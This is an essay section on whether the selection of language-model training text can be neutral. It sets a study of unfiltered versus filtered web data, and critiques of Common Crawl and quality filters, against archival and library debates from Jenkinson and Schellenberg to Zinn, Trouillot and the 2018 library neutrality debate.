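A corpus builder who applied no filters would be much like Jenkinson's archivist, taking whatever arrived. Until recently, the strong practical case against this was that models trained on filtered text performed better. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests whether that remains true when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simpler methods tend to outperform those built on human expertise as computing power grows.

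They started from a collection of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl's text from before 2023. Training on all of it was far beyond their budget, so they drew random samples, which they call pools, of about 670 million to 10 billion tokens. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each set of text they looked for the best result that any amount of computing could produce:

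L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here D is the text, M the number of parameters, N the length of training and A the training procedure. The loss, ℓ, is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the actual next token. Long training on a small pool repeats the same text many times.

On the 670-million-token pool, the team compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

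| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of very common English words, such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three filters above and several similar ones | 13% |
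| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The smallest model did badly on the unfiltered pool. Even after training on 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, it showed no sign of ever catching up with the first four filtered versions. For models of 330 million parameters or more the picture changed. The unfiltered pool began behind, then overtook all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough, and the larger the model, the earlier this crossing point came. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a model of 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool. (Guessing at random would give about 10.8.)

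The strictest filter kept only 2.1 percent of 670 million tokens, or about 14 million, so it might have lost only because it left too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave that version 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered pool still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

They then made the pool worse on purpose. In one test they added documents of gibberish, built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters. In another they added real web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original pool, which left only about a tenth of the documents intact. Both additions made small models perform worse. The gap between the degraded and clean pools narrowed as models grew, and at 330 million parameters the scrambled pages helped. After about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture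 except the largest beat the clean pool. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, and a large model can apparently learn something from that. However, the scrambled pages removed the model's advantage in predicting the first word of a document, where it has no context for detecting whether the page is scrambled.

The proposed explanation is that a large model has enough parameters to handle bad text separately from good text, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. The team proves a version of this for a much simpler, linear model, in which several unrelated tasks stop interfering with each other once the model has enough capacity to represent them all.

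Bigger pools make the crossing point harder to reach. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through the pool of 2 billion and ten through the pool of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model reached a crossing point on the smallest pool but not on the largest. The team used results like these to project how much computing all 240 trillion tokens would need to beat RefinedWeb. They applied the standard estimate that training takes about 6 × M × N arithmetic operations, with N counted in tokens. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter and the other four passes through the text, and both came out near 10³⁰ operations.

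That is about 2,000 times 5 × 10²⁶, the paper's best estimate for the largest current training runs, and ten times the level projected for 2030 in a forecast it cites. With four passes, the formula implies a model of roughly 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extrapolates a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger, and it covers only RefinedWeb, not the stricter DCLM-Baseline. I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

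A company that dropped its filters now would probably get a worse model for the same money, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever computing is the bottleneck. But their results weaken one common justification for filtering. If a quality classifier is a way to save computing, its makers cannot also claim that language modelling requires its exclusions, since they could have kept the volunteer's page by spending more on computing.

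### What a lower loss shows

The experiments measure how well a model predicts text, not what opinions it has or whether it treats tenants and landlords alike. A corpus could produce a model that predicts text extremely well but has very lopsided views. The models in the experiments also had no post-training.

The loss figures are averages over three test collections: the English part of C4, which its makers had already filtered with a blocklist; FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text; and Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. The unfiltered pool therefore did better at predicting the kind of text that filters are designed to favour, which makes its performance more impressive. But this choice of test text is a problem for a claim of impartiality, because the experiment removes human selection from the training text and still relies on it to decide what counts as doing well.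 The team also ran three question-answering tests, on science and on physical and social common sense, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends.

Mohri and colleagues do expect harm from text that looks normal but is wrong. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages matching questions from a standard knowledge test and asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most pages did neither. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero.

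This check needs an answer key, and on many of the questions that make people ask for an objective corpus there is none. An appendix to the paper contains a simple model that helps to show what would happen with those. It supposes that a large, well-trained model answers a question x by a kind of weighted vote among the training examples:

P(y | x) = (total similarity to x of the examples with answer y) / (total similarity to x of all examples)

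When a question has one correct answer, a filter improves the model if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose instead that the question is whether a rent strike was justified. If the relevant pages are all equally similar to the question and 70 in 100 take the landlord's side, the model will take that side with a probability of 70 percent. Nobody can say that a filter improves on this until someone decides what the share should be. Anyone who leaves the pages alone is in effect deciding too, by accepting the proportions in which people happened to publish.

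Those proportions depend on who has the time, money and motive to write. The comparison with Jenkinson fails here because his argument depended on records that were by-products of other business. Some web text is like that, such as a forum thread about a broken boiler, but companies publish to sell, campaigners publish to persuade, and governments run state media partly to influence what readers believe. Text written to influence readers is not impartial in Jenkinson's sense, no matter how passively someone collects it.

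A weaker version of the argument survives. Hardly anyone writing a web page in 2010 was trying to influence a language model, just as the accountant was not trying to influence what later readers thought of Shakespeare, so the page was impartial in that one respect. The pool in these experiments ends before 2023 and probably contains little text written by AI. Later crawls will contain more, and publishers who know that models learn from their pages have a reason to write with models in mind. Jenkinson had a similar fear about administrators writing records with future historians in mind.

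### What the crawler and the site owners leave out

Even the "unfiltered" pool contains only the pages that Common Crawl chose to fetch. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes how Common Crawl ranks sites by a measure called harmonic centrality and gives priority to those with high scores. The score of a site x is a sum over all other sites y:

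H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The distance d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds a half, and a site with no route to x adds nothing. A national newspaper, which thousands of sites link to, scores very high. A history society with links from the parish council and a local pub scores much lower, so the crawler is less likely to reach the page about the strike. Baack concludes that communities with little presence online are less likely to appear in the archive.

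Anyone who ran this calculation on the same links would get the same ranking, so it works well as an impersonal standard. It meets the standard of non-interference less well, because people chose the formula and the ranking reflects the preferences of everyone who decided whether a site was worth linking to.

Site owners also make choices. An owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl respects these requests. Baack names Facebook and the *New York Times* among the sites that block it from most or all of their pages. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked such restrictions on the sites behind C4. In one year, between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions closed off about 5 percent of all the text in C4 and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

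Most of this came after the period that the Stanford pool covers, so a new unfiltered crawl would contain a different selection of pages from the one in the experiments. The difference would probably not be random, because a newspaper that depends on subscriptions has good reason to block crawlers, while an organisation that publishes to persuade has good reason to let them in. Under Jenkinson's rule, a corpus builder has no grounds for correcting this, because an owner who withdraws pages for business reasons is doing what Jenkinson asked the administrator to do.

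## The view that trained selectors can choose fairly

Theodore Schellenberg thought archivists could no longer avoid choosing what to keep. The US National Archives, where he worked, had far more paper than it could store, and he expected trained archivists to decide what was worth keeping. Librarians had long claimed a similar role, and Lester Asheim wrote its best-known defence in 1953. Schellenberg hoped selectors could follow impersonal standards, while Asheim had more doubts about the standards and relied on the selector's attitude instead.

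### Schellenberg's two kinds of value

Schellenberg (1956), in *Archives and Records Management Resources*, gave two reasons for destroying most government records: no country could afford to keep them all, and scholars could not find their way through them if it did. He distinguished records' value to the office that made them from their later value to anyone else. Jenkinson's Golden Rule preserves what the office needs to carry on its work, so it protects only the first. Schellenberg thought archives exist mainly for later users, and he divided the value of records to those users into two kinds.

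Records have *evidential value* if they show how the organisation that produced them was structured and how it worked. His example was the Office of Price Administration, where he had been records officer. The agency controlled prices and rationed goods in the United States during the Second World War. Its staff kept less than 1 percent of the papers on its main programmes, but they kept some from every level, from the national office to local boards, so that a historian could see how the agency ran each programme.

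Records have *informational value* if they contain useful facts about the people, things or events that the organisation dealt with. The US census returns of 1790 to 1880 contain little about the census office, but from 1850 they usually give the name, age and birthplace of every free inhabitant. Most questions about the population can be answered from published statistics, but a historian tracing where an immigrant group settled may need the returns, because only the names identify its members.

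A city housing department's file on the 1970s rent strike could have both kinds of value. It might show how officials decided whether to send inspectors and also record who the tenants were and what was wrong with their flats.

Schellenberg claimed more objectivity for some of these judgments than for others. He called the test of evidential value an objective approach, and thought that archivists' training in historical method equipped them to take it. Hardly any archivist would deny that a government should keep evidence of how each agency worked, so they would disagree only about how much to keep. For informational value he proposed three tests:

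- uniqueness, meaning that no other source has the information in as complete and usable a form
- form, meaning how concentrated the information is and how easily people can use the records
- importance, meaning what the information will matter for, and to whom

The first two have factual answers, but Schellenberg admitted that in judging importance the archivist enters "the realm of the imponderable". He advised archivists to judge importance last and to consult specialists when they didn't know enough themselves. The National Archives consulted experts on military history, the American West and public administration about over 65,000 cubic feet of federal accounting records.

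This is a modest kind of objectivity. Schellenberg wrote that the standards could never be exact and that archivists need not apply them consistently. He saw an advantage in disagreement, since one archive may preserve what another throws away. But this helps only if the archives choose independently. Corpus builders often reuse each other's filters, so when one builder rejects a page, others may well reject it for the same reason.

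Some archivists reject the whole idea. According to *Et Tu Schellenberg?*, a reply to the archival theorist Luciana Duranti, she concluded that ranking records by value and destroying the less valuable ones conflicts with traditional archival theory. Her conclusion is close to Jenkinson's position.

Trained people can also agree on a slant. Schellenberg taught that the lower an office is in an agency's hierarchy, the less valuable its records generally are. Two archivists who followed this advice would probably both keep the housing commissioner's memos and discard most of the complaints tenants handed to a junior clerk. Their standard would be impersonal, because the choices would not depend on which archivist made them, but the tenants would have good reason to object to it.

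Schellenberg also insisted that no technique could turn appraisal into "a mechanical operation". A corpus builder with billions of pages has to attempt this, and the test of uniqueness shows one drawback. An archivist applies the test by comparing a record with the other sources on its subject, whereas a quality classifier scores each page alone. If the volunteer's web page is the only surviving account of the rent strike, Schellenberg's archivist has a strong reason to keep it, but being the only account does not raise the page's classifier score.

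### Asheim on selection and censorship

Asheim (1953) wrote *Not Censorship But Selection* while anti-communist campaigners were scrutinizing library collections. In 1951, the city council of Burbank, California, voted to support a proposal to label "subversive and immoral" books in the state's public libraries, then backed down after local protests (Mediavilla, 1997, *The War on Books and Ideas*). Librarians opposed such proposals as censorship, but they regularly rejected books themselves. Asheim asked whether they were justified in calling their own decisions anything other than censorship.

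Asheim first set aside cases where the law decides, since a librarian who obeys a ban has made no choice. He then discussed James Joyce's novel *Ulysses*, which the US courts cleared for general circulation in 1933. A reader might not find it because customs officers had kept it out of the country, because a local pressure group had forced the library to remove it, or because the librarian had decided not to buy it. Asheim conceded that the reader ends up without the book in all three cases.

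Librarians control only their own shelves, while censors try to control everyone's, but Asheim did not think this difference was enough to separate selection from censorship. In many towns the library was the only real source of books, so judging by reach alone would give absurd results. A small-town library that could not afford an expensive scholarly work would be a censor, while a large city library that refused a book of minority political opinion would not. Limited money and space force every library to leave books out, but Asheim admitted that librarians would refuse some books even with unlimited funds.

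Nor did the difference lie in the standards. Librarians and censors both consider:

- the author's intent, though readers tend to find an opinion more sincere when they share it
- literary merit, though people usually think that a book they dislike is badly written
- the likely effect on readers, about which there was almost no evidence either way
- the customs of the time and place, though nearly all the great classics departed from them

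Asheim therefore looked at how people apply these standards. Selectors look for reasons to keep a book, judge the whole work on its contents, and let its strengths outweigh minor faults. They also trust readers to use their own intelligence. Censors look for reasons to reject a book, and they can usually find one because almost every book has a fault. They may condemn it for a single phrase, so that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages", or for something outside it, such as the author's politics. They also worry about what the book might do to its weakest readers.

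He compared the two to a surgeon and a sadist who each amputate a leg, though only the surgeon is trying to save a life. The comparison supports his claim that motive matters. It is less reassuring about libraries, because patients know they have lost a leg and can ask why, whereas library users seldom learn which books the librarian turned down.

Asheim returned to the subject thirty years later, in 1983, describing the librarian's responsibility as "the defense of access to ideas", and to information, pleasure and knowledge (quoted in Osburn, 1990, *Impact of Collection Management Practices on Intellectual Freedom*). This description emphasizes what readers can reach, which an outsider can observe more easily than a librarian's attitude.

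The Library Bill of Rights is a statement of principles that the American Library Association first adopted in 1939. Under its modern text, libraries should provide material "presenting all points of view on current and historical issues". This requires libraries to include every view but doesn't specify how much material each should get. Osburn calls the inclusion of different views "diversity" and the proportions among them "balance", and points out that a collection can have either without the other.

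Including a book in a collection helps a library's readers more than it helps the users of a language model trained on that collection. If a library has forty books by landlords and one by a tenant, a reader who wants the tenant's book can still find it. But when a model is trained on the same books, a user who asks it about rent strikes may never see the tenant's side.

### Librarians who avoided trouble

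The main weakness in Asheim's argument is that motives are hard to see and people describe their own generously. He recognized this and proposed checking what selectors say against what they do. But he had already shown that selection and censorship can look the same from outside, so this check may not tell them apart. Osburn notes that the usual criteria in a collection policy, such as author, treatment and publisher, would also serve as a list of grounds for censorship. He suggests that a selector applies the policy as a whole, while a censor seizes on one part of it. If the library has a written policy, an outsider can at least compare its decisions with that policy.

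The sociologist Marjorie Fiske collected the best-known evidence on selectors' motives. Members of the California Library Association wanted to know how outside pressure was affecting libraries, and a liberal foundation, the Fund for the Republic, paid for a study. Between 1956 and 1958, Fiske's team conducted 204 interviews in 26 communities chosen to vary in size, growth rate, ethnic composition and location. Latham (2014), in *Heat, Humility, and Hubris*, reports that the team interviewed 156 librarians and 48 school administrators. Fiske published the full results as *Book Selection and Censorship* (1959).

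Nearly half of those interviewed expressed firm convictions about the freedom to read. Yet nearly two-thirds of the librarians described deciding not to buy a book because someone might find it or its author controversial, and nearly one-fifth habitually avoided all controversial material. Mediavilla adds that over 80 percent of the libraries restricted the circulation of some items, and that controversial items had permanently disappeared from collections in nearly a third of the jurisdictions.

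Fiske found little sign of complaints from outside. The librarians seem mostly to have been reacting to objections they expected. One avoided books about communism, explaining "I do not trust my own judgment" and adding that a person who had travelled a lot might seem dangerous to some people. Asheim had held that a librarian who rejects a book to avoid trouble is censoring, even if nobody has complained. Belonging to a professional association made no difference to how restrictive the librarians were.

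The librarians with restrictive attitudes usually described their job as meeting public demand. That is a respectable standard, and a librarian who follows it honestly will buy few unpopular political tracts. Nobody could tell from the shelves alone whether such a librarian was serving readers or avoiding controversy. An observer can also mistake a judgment about quality for restrictiveness. David Sabsay, reviewing the study in 1959, complained that Fiske's approach branded librarians as restrictive for not buying *Peyton Place*, a racy novel that he thought had little merit.

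The figures should be treated with some caution. Interviewers took notes by hand, or wrote them up from memory if someone objected. Latham points out that Fiske never defined restrictive behaviour and that the original data have not been found. The two-thirds figure may also include both librarians who avoided a single book once and librarians who avoided books every month. At a symposium on the findings, the sociologist Talcott Parsons attributed much of the timidity to the fact that most librarians were women. Latham rejects this explanation and thinks it distracted people from asking how much authority librarians had to make their own decisions.

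Despite these faults, the study is good evidence that selectors who believe in the freedom to read do not reliably act on that belief. The librarians revealed their motives because an interviewer asked about them, but an interview may not reveal other motives. *Potential Collection Development Bias*, a later article on how librarians choose, reports that Fiske recognised both conscious and "subconscious" censorship.

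### Asheim's test applied to filters

By 2002 some libraries had installed filtering software on their public computers and were defending it as ordinary selection. In *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, Pinnell-Stevens called this censorship. The libraries used the software to keep people away from objectionable pages, not to find valuable ones, and the software's producers kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so librarians could not review what they were excluding. Pinnell-Stevens noted that courts also consider an institution's motives.

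Corpus builders are in a better position, because they can read their own blocklists and inspect what they remove. Asheim's contrasts still bring out a real difference between two common kinds of filter. Take a word blocklist like the one that C4's makers used. If b is the number of times that listed words occur on a page, the rule is:

keep the page if b = 0

The rule contains only reasons to reject a page, and one word is enough to reject it, however good the rest of the page is. The rule therefore fails two parts of Asheim's test outright.

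A simple quality classifier works by addition. During its training, a program gives each feature of the text, such as a word or short phrase, a weight that depends on whether it is more typical of the good examples or the bad ones. The rule is then:

keep the page if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

Here x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each feature on the page, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and t is a threshold that the makers set. The landlord's slur may count against the volunteer's page, but several good paragraphs can outweigh it. This weighing is much closer to what Asheim wanted from a selector.

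A classifier resembles a human selector only in part. A person can recognise an unexpected virtue in a book, but a classifier can favour only the features it learned to favour from its makers' examples. Olmo 3's classifier, for instance, would probably give a list of strikers' names a very low score.

It also makes no mathematical difference whether the makers set out to find good pages or bad ones. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability q that a page is good, and the makers keep every page where q is at least 0.9. They would keep the same pages if they called 1 − q the probability that a page is bad and removed everything above 0.1, though that sounds more like censorship than selection. The threshold does affect which pages are kept, because a high one leaves out any page whose merit is in doubt.

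Asheim's point about trusting readers is harder to apply to a training corpus, since the model is trained on the corpus and people see only the model's answers. A builder who removes gibberish so that a small model will learn faster isn't showing distrust of anyone, but one who removes arguments for rent strikes because users might find them persuasive is doing what Asheim objected to. Slurs are a more difficult case, because a developer may reasonably want a model that does not insult people, but a word blocklist will also remove history that those people might want included.

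The larger problem is that a classifier's makers have motives, and they choose its examples and threshold. A company that wanted fewer pages by tenants' groups could use landlords' guides as its examples of good writing. The resulting classifier would score whole pages for merit, so it would seem to pass Asheim's test. The test can also be too harsh. RefinedWeb's blocklist of sites fails it because a page's address is as external to the content as an author's politics, even though RefinedWeb's makers partly wanted to protect writing by minorities.

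Legal pressure makes motives even harder to judge. Asheim would not have blamed a Chinese provider for removing what the law forbids. But a provider that removed much more, in case officials were stricter than the published standard, would be acting like Fiske's librarians.

Filter builders often want better test scores and have no opinion about the pages a filter removes, as was true of some of the choices made for Dolma. Asheim was writing about people who had formed a view of a book, so his distinction does not cover someone who discards a page because the average test score went up. Still, it seems fair to hold builders responsible for a side effect once they know about it. If they learned from an audit that a filter removed most pages by tenants and few by landlords, and kept it anyway, they would have decided that the better scores were worth the loss.

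## The view that every collection takes a side

The historian Howard Zinn argued in *Secrecy, Archives, and the Public Interest* (1977) that archivists take sides by doing their ordinary jobs without asking who benefits. He first made the case in a 1970 talk to the Society of American Archivists, where he called the archivist's supposed neutrality "a fake". On this view, corpus builders take sides in a similar way when they discard a page because the average test score went up without it, though they may have no opinion about the page.

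### Archives that favour the powerful by default

In Zinn's explanation, governments, businesses and the armed forces have the money to produce records, store them and decide who may see them. Archivists add to this advantage through seemingly harmless preferences for writing over speech, individuals over movements, the past over the present, and existing papers over unrecorded experiences. Zinn guessed, for example, that more money was going into the papers of President John Adams than into recording the experiences of soldiers in Vietnam. These biases require "no malfeasance on the part of archivists, only passivity".

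Zinn offered this as a guess from limited experience and supported it with a handful of cases. A federal commission was supporting the publication of the papers of thirty-three Americans, only one of whom, Booker T. Washington, was Black. During the civil rights movement, Zinn had written from the South to ask Columbia University's oral history collection to record what was happening there. The staff declined, citing money and priorities. By the time of his talk, the collection had a $120,000 grant to interview members of the Eisenhower administration. These cases show that some institutions neglected ordinary people, but not how many did.

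In *The Archival Edge*, his 1974 presidential address to the same society, the archivist Gerald Ham agreed that passive collecting had distorted the record. He pointed out that none of the archival guides in one midwestern state mentioned brewing, so a researcher in a thousand years might conclude that nobody in Milwaukee had ever made beer. This gap doesn't fit Zinn's explanation very well, because brewers were rich and archivists had overlooked them anyway. It suggests that disorganisation also leaves things out.

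Ham also had figures on what American archives were acquiring. Over thirty years, personal and family papers had fallen from 38 percent of reported acquisitions to 14 percent, while records of labour, protest and social welfare had risen from under 1 percent to nearly a quarter. Acquisitions vary in size, so these shares don't show how much of each kind of material the archives held. But they show that archivists could change what they collected, and that many were already doing so when Zinn complained.

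Part of the change came from archivists who went looking for records. Ham believed his institution's collections on the civil rights, student and anti-war movements would probably not exist if his staff had waited, because many of the groups soon dissolved. An archivist who followed Jenkinson's advice to take only what arrived would have received very little from them. Ham wanted archivists to plan together, borrow sampling methods from the social sciences and aim for a representative record of human experience, because he thought an archivist would otherwise be no more than "a weathervane moved by the changing winds of historiography".

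### Four moments at which silences enter history

Archivists and historians use the term *archival silence* for the absence of people or events from a collection, whether by chance, neglect or intent. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot distinguished four moments at which silences arise and followed one man through all of them. Silences arise when people make sources, assemble archives, write narratives, and decide afterwards what was significant.

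Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci was an African-born slave, probably from the Congo, who became a leader of the Haitian Revolution in 1791 and later a colonel. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army with secret orders to restore slavery. Sans Souci's superior, Henry Christophe, surrendered and fought for the French for several months. Sans Souci served under them for less than a month before he rebelled, and his guerrillas did great damage. The French commander told Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in a single day's offensive. When Christophe changed sides again, Sans Souci refused to obey a man he regarded as a traitor. Christophe invited him to a meeting, where Christophe's soldiers killed him.

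In the first moment, someone has to notice an event and leave a trace of it. Christophe, who later became king, had a British painter make his portrait, but no picture of the colonel is known. The first written mention of the colonel is by a minor French official whom the rebels had captured. The official spent one night in his camp and described him only as a black slave and "a very bad lot".

A silence at this stage can occur without any wish to hide something. Trouillot notes that planters in the Caribbean often left newborn slaves out of their books because so many babies died that it was easier to wait and add the survivors later. The planters weren't trying to conceal births, and cared a great deal about them because they affected the supply of labour. Slavery made it possible to treat a child this way, but the immediate reason for the omission was convenience in bookkeeping.

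The second moment is the making of archives, when people gather and sort the sources. The papers that the last French commander preserved contain more than fifty entries about General Fressinet, a minor French officer. They contain eleven about Christophe and one about Sans Souci, though both men had given the French far more trouble than Fressinet did, probably because French officers wrote mainly to and about each other. Jenkinson would have approved of these records because officers made them to run a campaign, but anyone who relied on them would badly underestimate Sans Souci's importance.

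In the third moment, historians retrieve facts and make a story of them. Trouillot based his account of Sans Souci only on published sources, which contained enough for a short portrait. Earlier writers had read many of these sources but used very little of the material on him. When they mentioned him, they usually left out his rank of colonel, his origins and even his first name. They described the war as a contest between the French and the revolutionaries, so the fighting among the revolutionaries appeared only in fragments within other stories.

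The fourth moment is when people decide what the past meant. About ten years after the killing, Christophe built a palace on or within a few yards of the spot and called it Sans Souci. Many foreign writers assumed he had borrowed the name from Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. One biographer knew that Christophe's murdered enemy had the same name but treated this as a coincidence. The palace is now one of Haiti's best-known monuments, and almost every mention of it draws attention away from the murdered man.

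Trouillot's account of the king's motive is partly conjecture. He suggests that Christophe was imitating a legend from Dahomey, in West Africa, in which a conqueror builds a palace over a defeated ruler's body and names it after the dead ruler. Christophe had soldiers from Dahomey and may well have known the story. The evidence that historians neglected the colonel is much firmer, because anyone can compare their books with the sources they had.

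Trouillot also explains what a record loses when it lacks the participants' own words. A historian who knows only that workers agreed to stay at home on a certain day can't tell whether they were striking or had agreed to stay home if it snowed. Trouillot concludes that "a strike is a strike only if the workers think that they are striking", so a competent account needs their reasons. The same applies to the rent strike of the 1970s. The landlord's ledger could accurately record who had stopped paying without showing whether the two hundred families were protesting or had run out of money.

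For a training corpus, Trouillot's first moment is the writing of web pages, and the second is the crawling and filtering. Corpus builders control only the second. Even if they kept every page on the web, they would have nothing from tenants who never wrote about the strike. A model that answers questions about housing performs something like the third moment, and it may leave out information from pages in its corpus. Trouillot warned that different silences need different remedies, and restoring pages that a filter removed addresses only one kind.

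### Power and the archival sliver

In *Archives, Records, and Power*, Joan Schwartz and Terry Cook (2002) applied these criticisms to the archival profession, calling the neutral archivist the "central professional myth of the past century". Archivists help design record-keeping systems, choose a tiny fraction of the records to keep, describe them and decide how readers can reach them. At each step they influence what people can later know. Wealth matters even earlier, because "some can afford to create and maintain records, and some cannot". The myth also suited historians, who could treat the records they found as raw fact.

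They acknowledged that most archivists are not conspiring with anyone and that offices are often too chaotic to impose a single version of events. They also noted that readers can use official records against the officials who wrote them. A police file on the rent strike might be biased against the tenants and still be the best surviving evidence of what they demanded.

Verne Harris argued in *Claiming Less, Delivering More*, an article based on a 1997 talk, that even if South Africa's archivists kept every record in the country, the records would show only a sliver of what people had experienced. He was responding to archivists there who, soon after the end of apartheid, liked to describe their institutions as the nation's collective memory. Officials lose or destroy many records, and the National Archives aimed to preserve 5 percent of the public ones, so researchers get "a sliver of a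 sliver of a sliver".

A small collection is not necessarily a slanted one, as the random samples in the Chinese tests show. A sliver misrepresents the whole when some material is more likely to survive than other material, and the effect multiplies from one stage to the next. Suppose that landlords and tenants have equally many experiences worth recording, and that k₁, k₂ and k₃ are how many times likelier a landlord's experience is to pass each of three stages. The final ratio of landlords' to tenants' accounts is then:

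R = k₁ × k₂ × k₃

If a landlord is twice as likely as a tenant to write something down, twice as likely to keep it and twice as likely to interest an archivist, the landlord's account is eight times as likely to end up in the archive, even though no single step favours landlords by more than two to one. Biases multiply in the same way in a corpus whose pages must pass a crawler, a language detector and a quality classifier, provided that each favours the same people.

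Harris thought archivists could not solve this just by collecting more. He thought their main job was to explain the context of their records, including what was missing and their own part in the selection. A reader of a government letter would want to know who wrote it, which related papers an official had kept off the file, and why an archivist had saved that file and not another. In a later article, *The archival sliver*, he conceded that the influence of power on archives is most obvious under extreme conditions such as apartheid. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about applying his conclusions to a town council's records.

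### Quality and toxicity as measurements

Desai and colleagues apply this argument to training corpora using measurement theory, which social scientists use to study properties that nobody can observe directly. To count poor households, for example, a researcher must choose a stand-in for poverty, such as income below a certain level, and then ask whether it captures what people mean by the word. Using wealth instead of income would produce a different list of households.

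Text quality, like poverty, can't be observed directly, so corpus builders use stand-ins such as resemblance to Wikipedia. Researchers who measure poverty by income can at least argue about whether it fits an agreed idea of hardship, but Desai and colleagues point out that builders often don't say what they mean by quality, so nobody can check whether the score measures it. In practice the stand-in becomes the definition, so a builder who uses Wikipedia has decided that good text is impersonal and encyclopedic, and a tenant's angry diary will score low however truthful it is.

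Filtering out toxic text automatically also assumes that software can recognise toxic language without knowing the context, and that all readers would agree on what counts. The first assumption is wrong for the slur on the rent-strike page, which the landlord used as an insult and the volunteer quoted as evidence. Desai and colleagues conclude that removing text because of a word list is "at least partly a decision about who or what matters". They think keeping everything involves the same decision, since including abusive text in a well-known corpus can give it authority and help it spread.

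They find similar assumptions in how builders treat privacy. Builders commonly look for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and remove duplicates because models are more likely to repeat text that appears many times in their training data. This approach treats privacy as a set of separate pieces of information that a model might leak. The list of strikers' names contains no phone numbers and appears only once, but it could still embarrass a former striker who now wants to rent a flat.

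These choices matter more because developers reuse existing collections. University researchers made BookCorpus for a project on comparing sentences. Google researchers later used it to train BERT, an influential language model, and other developers used it too. Critics then objected to some of its content and to likely breaches of copyright. Its makers no longer distribute it, but copies are still available.

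A builder could reply that "quality" means whatever improves a model's test scores. This is a fair answer, and the Dolma paper came close to giving it. But it moves the choice of values to the tests, which affected the mix of topics in Olmo 3's corpus. In some cases, the choice also hardly matters politically. Nearly any definition of quality will exclude a page of random letters, so having to choose a definition doesn't make every exclusion controversial.

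### The defence of neutrality

Luciana Duranti, who rejected the ranking of records by value, also saw a danger to public trust. In *The Concept of Appraisal and Archival Theory* (1994), she shared Jenkinson's view that records are impartial evidence and argued that society trusts archivists to keep that evidence intact. On this reasoning, an archivist who selects records to promote justice damages that evidence just as one who selects them to please a government does.

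The American archivist Mark Greene accepted more of the criticism. In *A Critique of Social Justice as an Archival Imperative* (2013), he agreed that archivists shape the record and accepted collecting from neglected groups, but he objected to making social justice a duty of the whole profession. Archivists disagree about what justice requires, and he feared that a profession committed to one answer would become politicised and lose its credibility.

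Greene's worry is partly practical, since a landlord who expects an archivist to use his papers against him will probably shred them, leaving historians of the rent strike with only the tenants' version. But people whom archives have ignored may not trust them either. An archive that refuses to seek out tenants' papers in order to seem neutral may keep the landlord's trust without earning the tenants'. People can also trust a record that doesn't deserve it. Between 1990 and 1994, the apartheid government destroyed huge volumes of public records to protect its secrets. An archivist who passively accepted what was left would have preserved the government's edited version.

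Librarians have had a similar dispute. In 1972 David Berninghausen, who ran a library school in Minnesota, argued in *Library Journal* that the American Library Association should not take positions on matters such as the Vietnam War. He thought librarians who campaigned as a profession could not credibly promise to supply all points of view. His opponents replied that silence was itself a position, usually one that favoured the status quo. They also pointed out that librarians already campaigned for some political values, including free expression.

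The association returned to the question in 2018 with a public debate on whether libraries are neutral. James LaRue, who led its Office for Intellectual Freedom, defended neutrality in how librarians serve people, give access and build collections. Chris Bourg, the director of libraries at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that libraries had never been neutral. In Bourg's view, a town makes a political choice when it taxes everyone to lend books for free, and librarians make more when they set budgets and opening hours and decide what to buy.

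The two sides were partly defending different claims. A librarian can admit that public libraries rest on political values and still refuse to hide books by the party she votes against. Neutrality in this sense is a rule of conduct that people can follow more or less faithfully. Bourg's examples show that following the rule is not enough, though not that it is impossible. A librarian who treats every visitor alike may still run a library that closes before most tenants finish work.

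Corpus builders can follow the archivist's rule against selecting material to help a party, although their standard of "quality" will still reflect somebody's values. The argument about trust applies to them less well. An archive's readers can inspect its records and judge for themselves whether the archivist deserves trust, but most chatbot users have no comparable way to judge the people who built the corpus.

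### Whether one selection can be fairer than another

All these critics have good grounds for saying that selection involves values. This does not imply that no selection is fairer than another, although some people infer that it does and conclude that a demand for objectivity can only be a demand for someone else's bias. Their inference needs a further premise, either that no values are better than others or that values never determine which of two collections is fairer.

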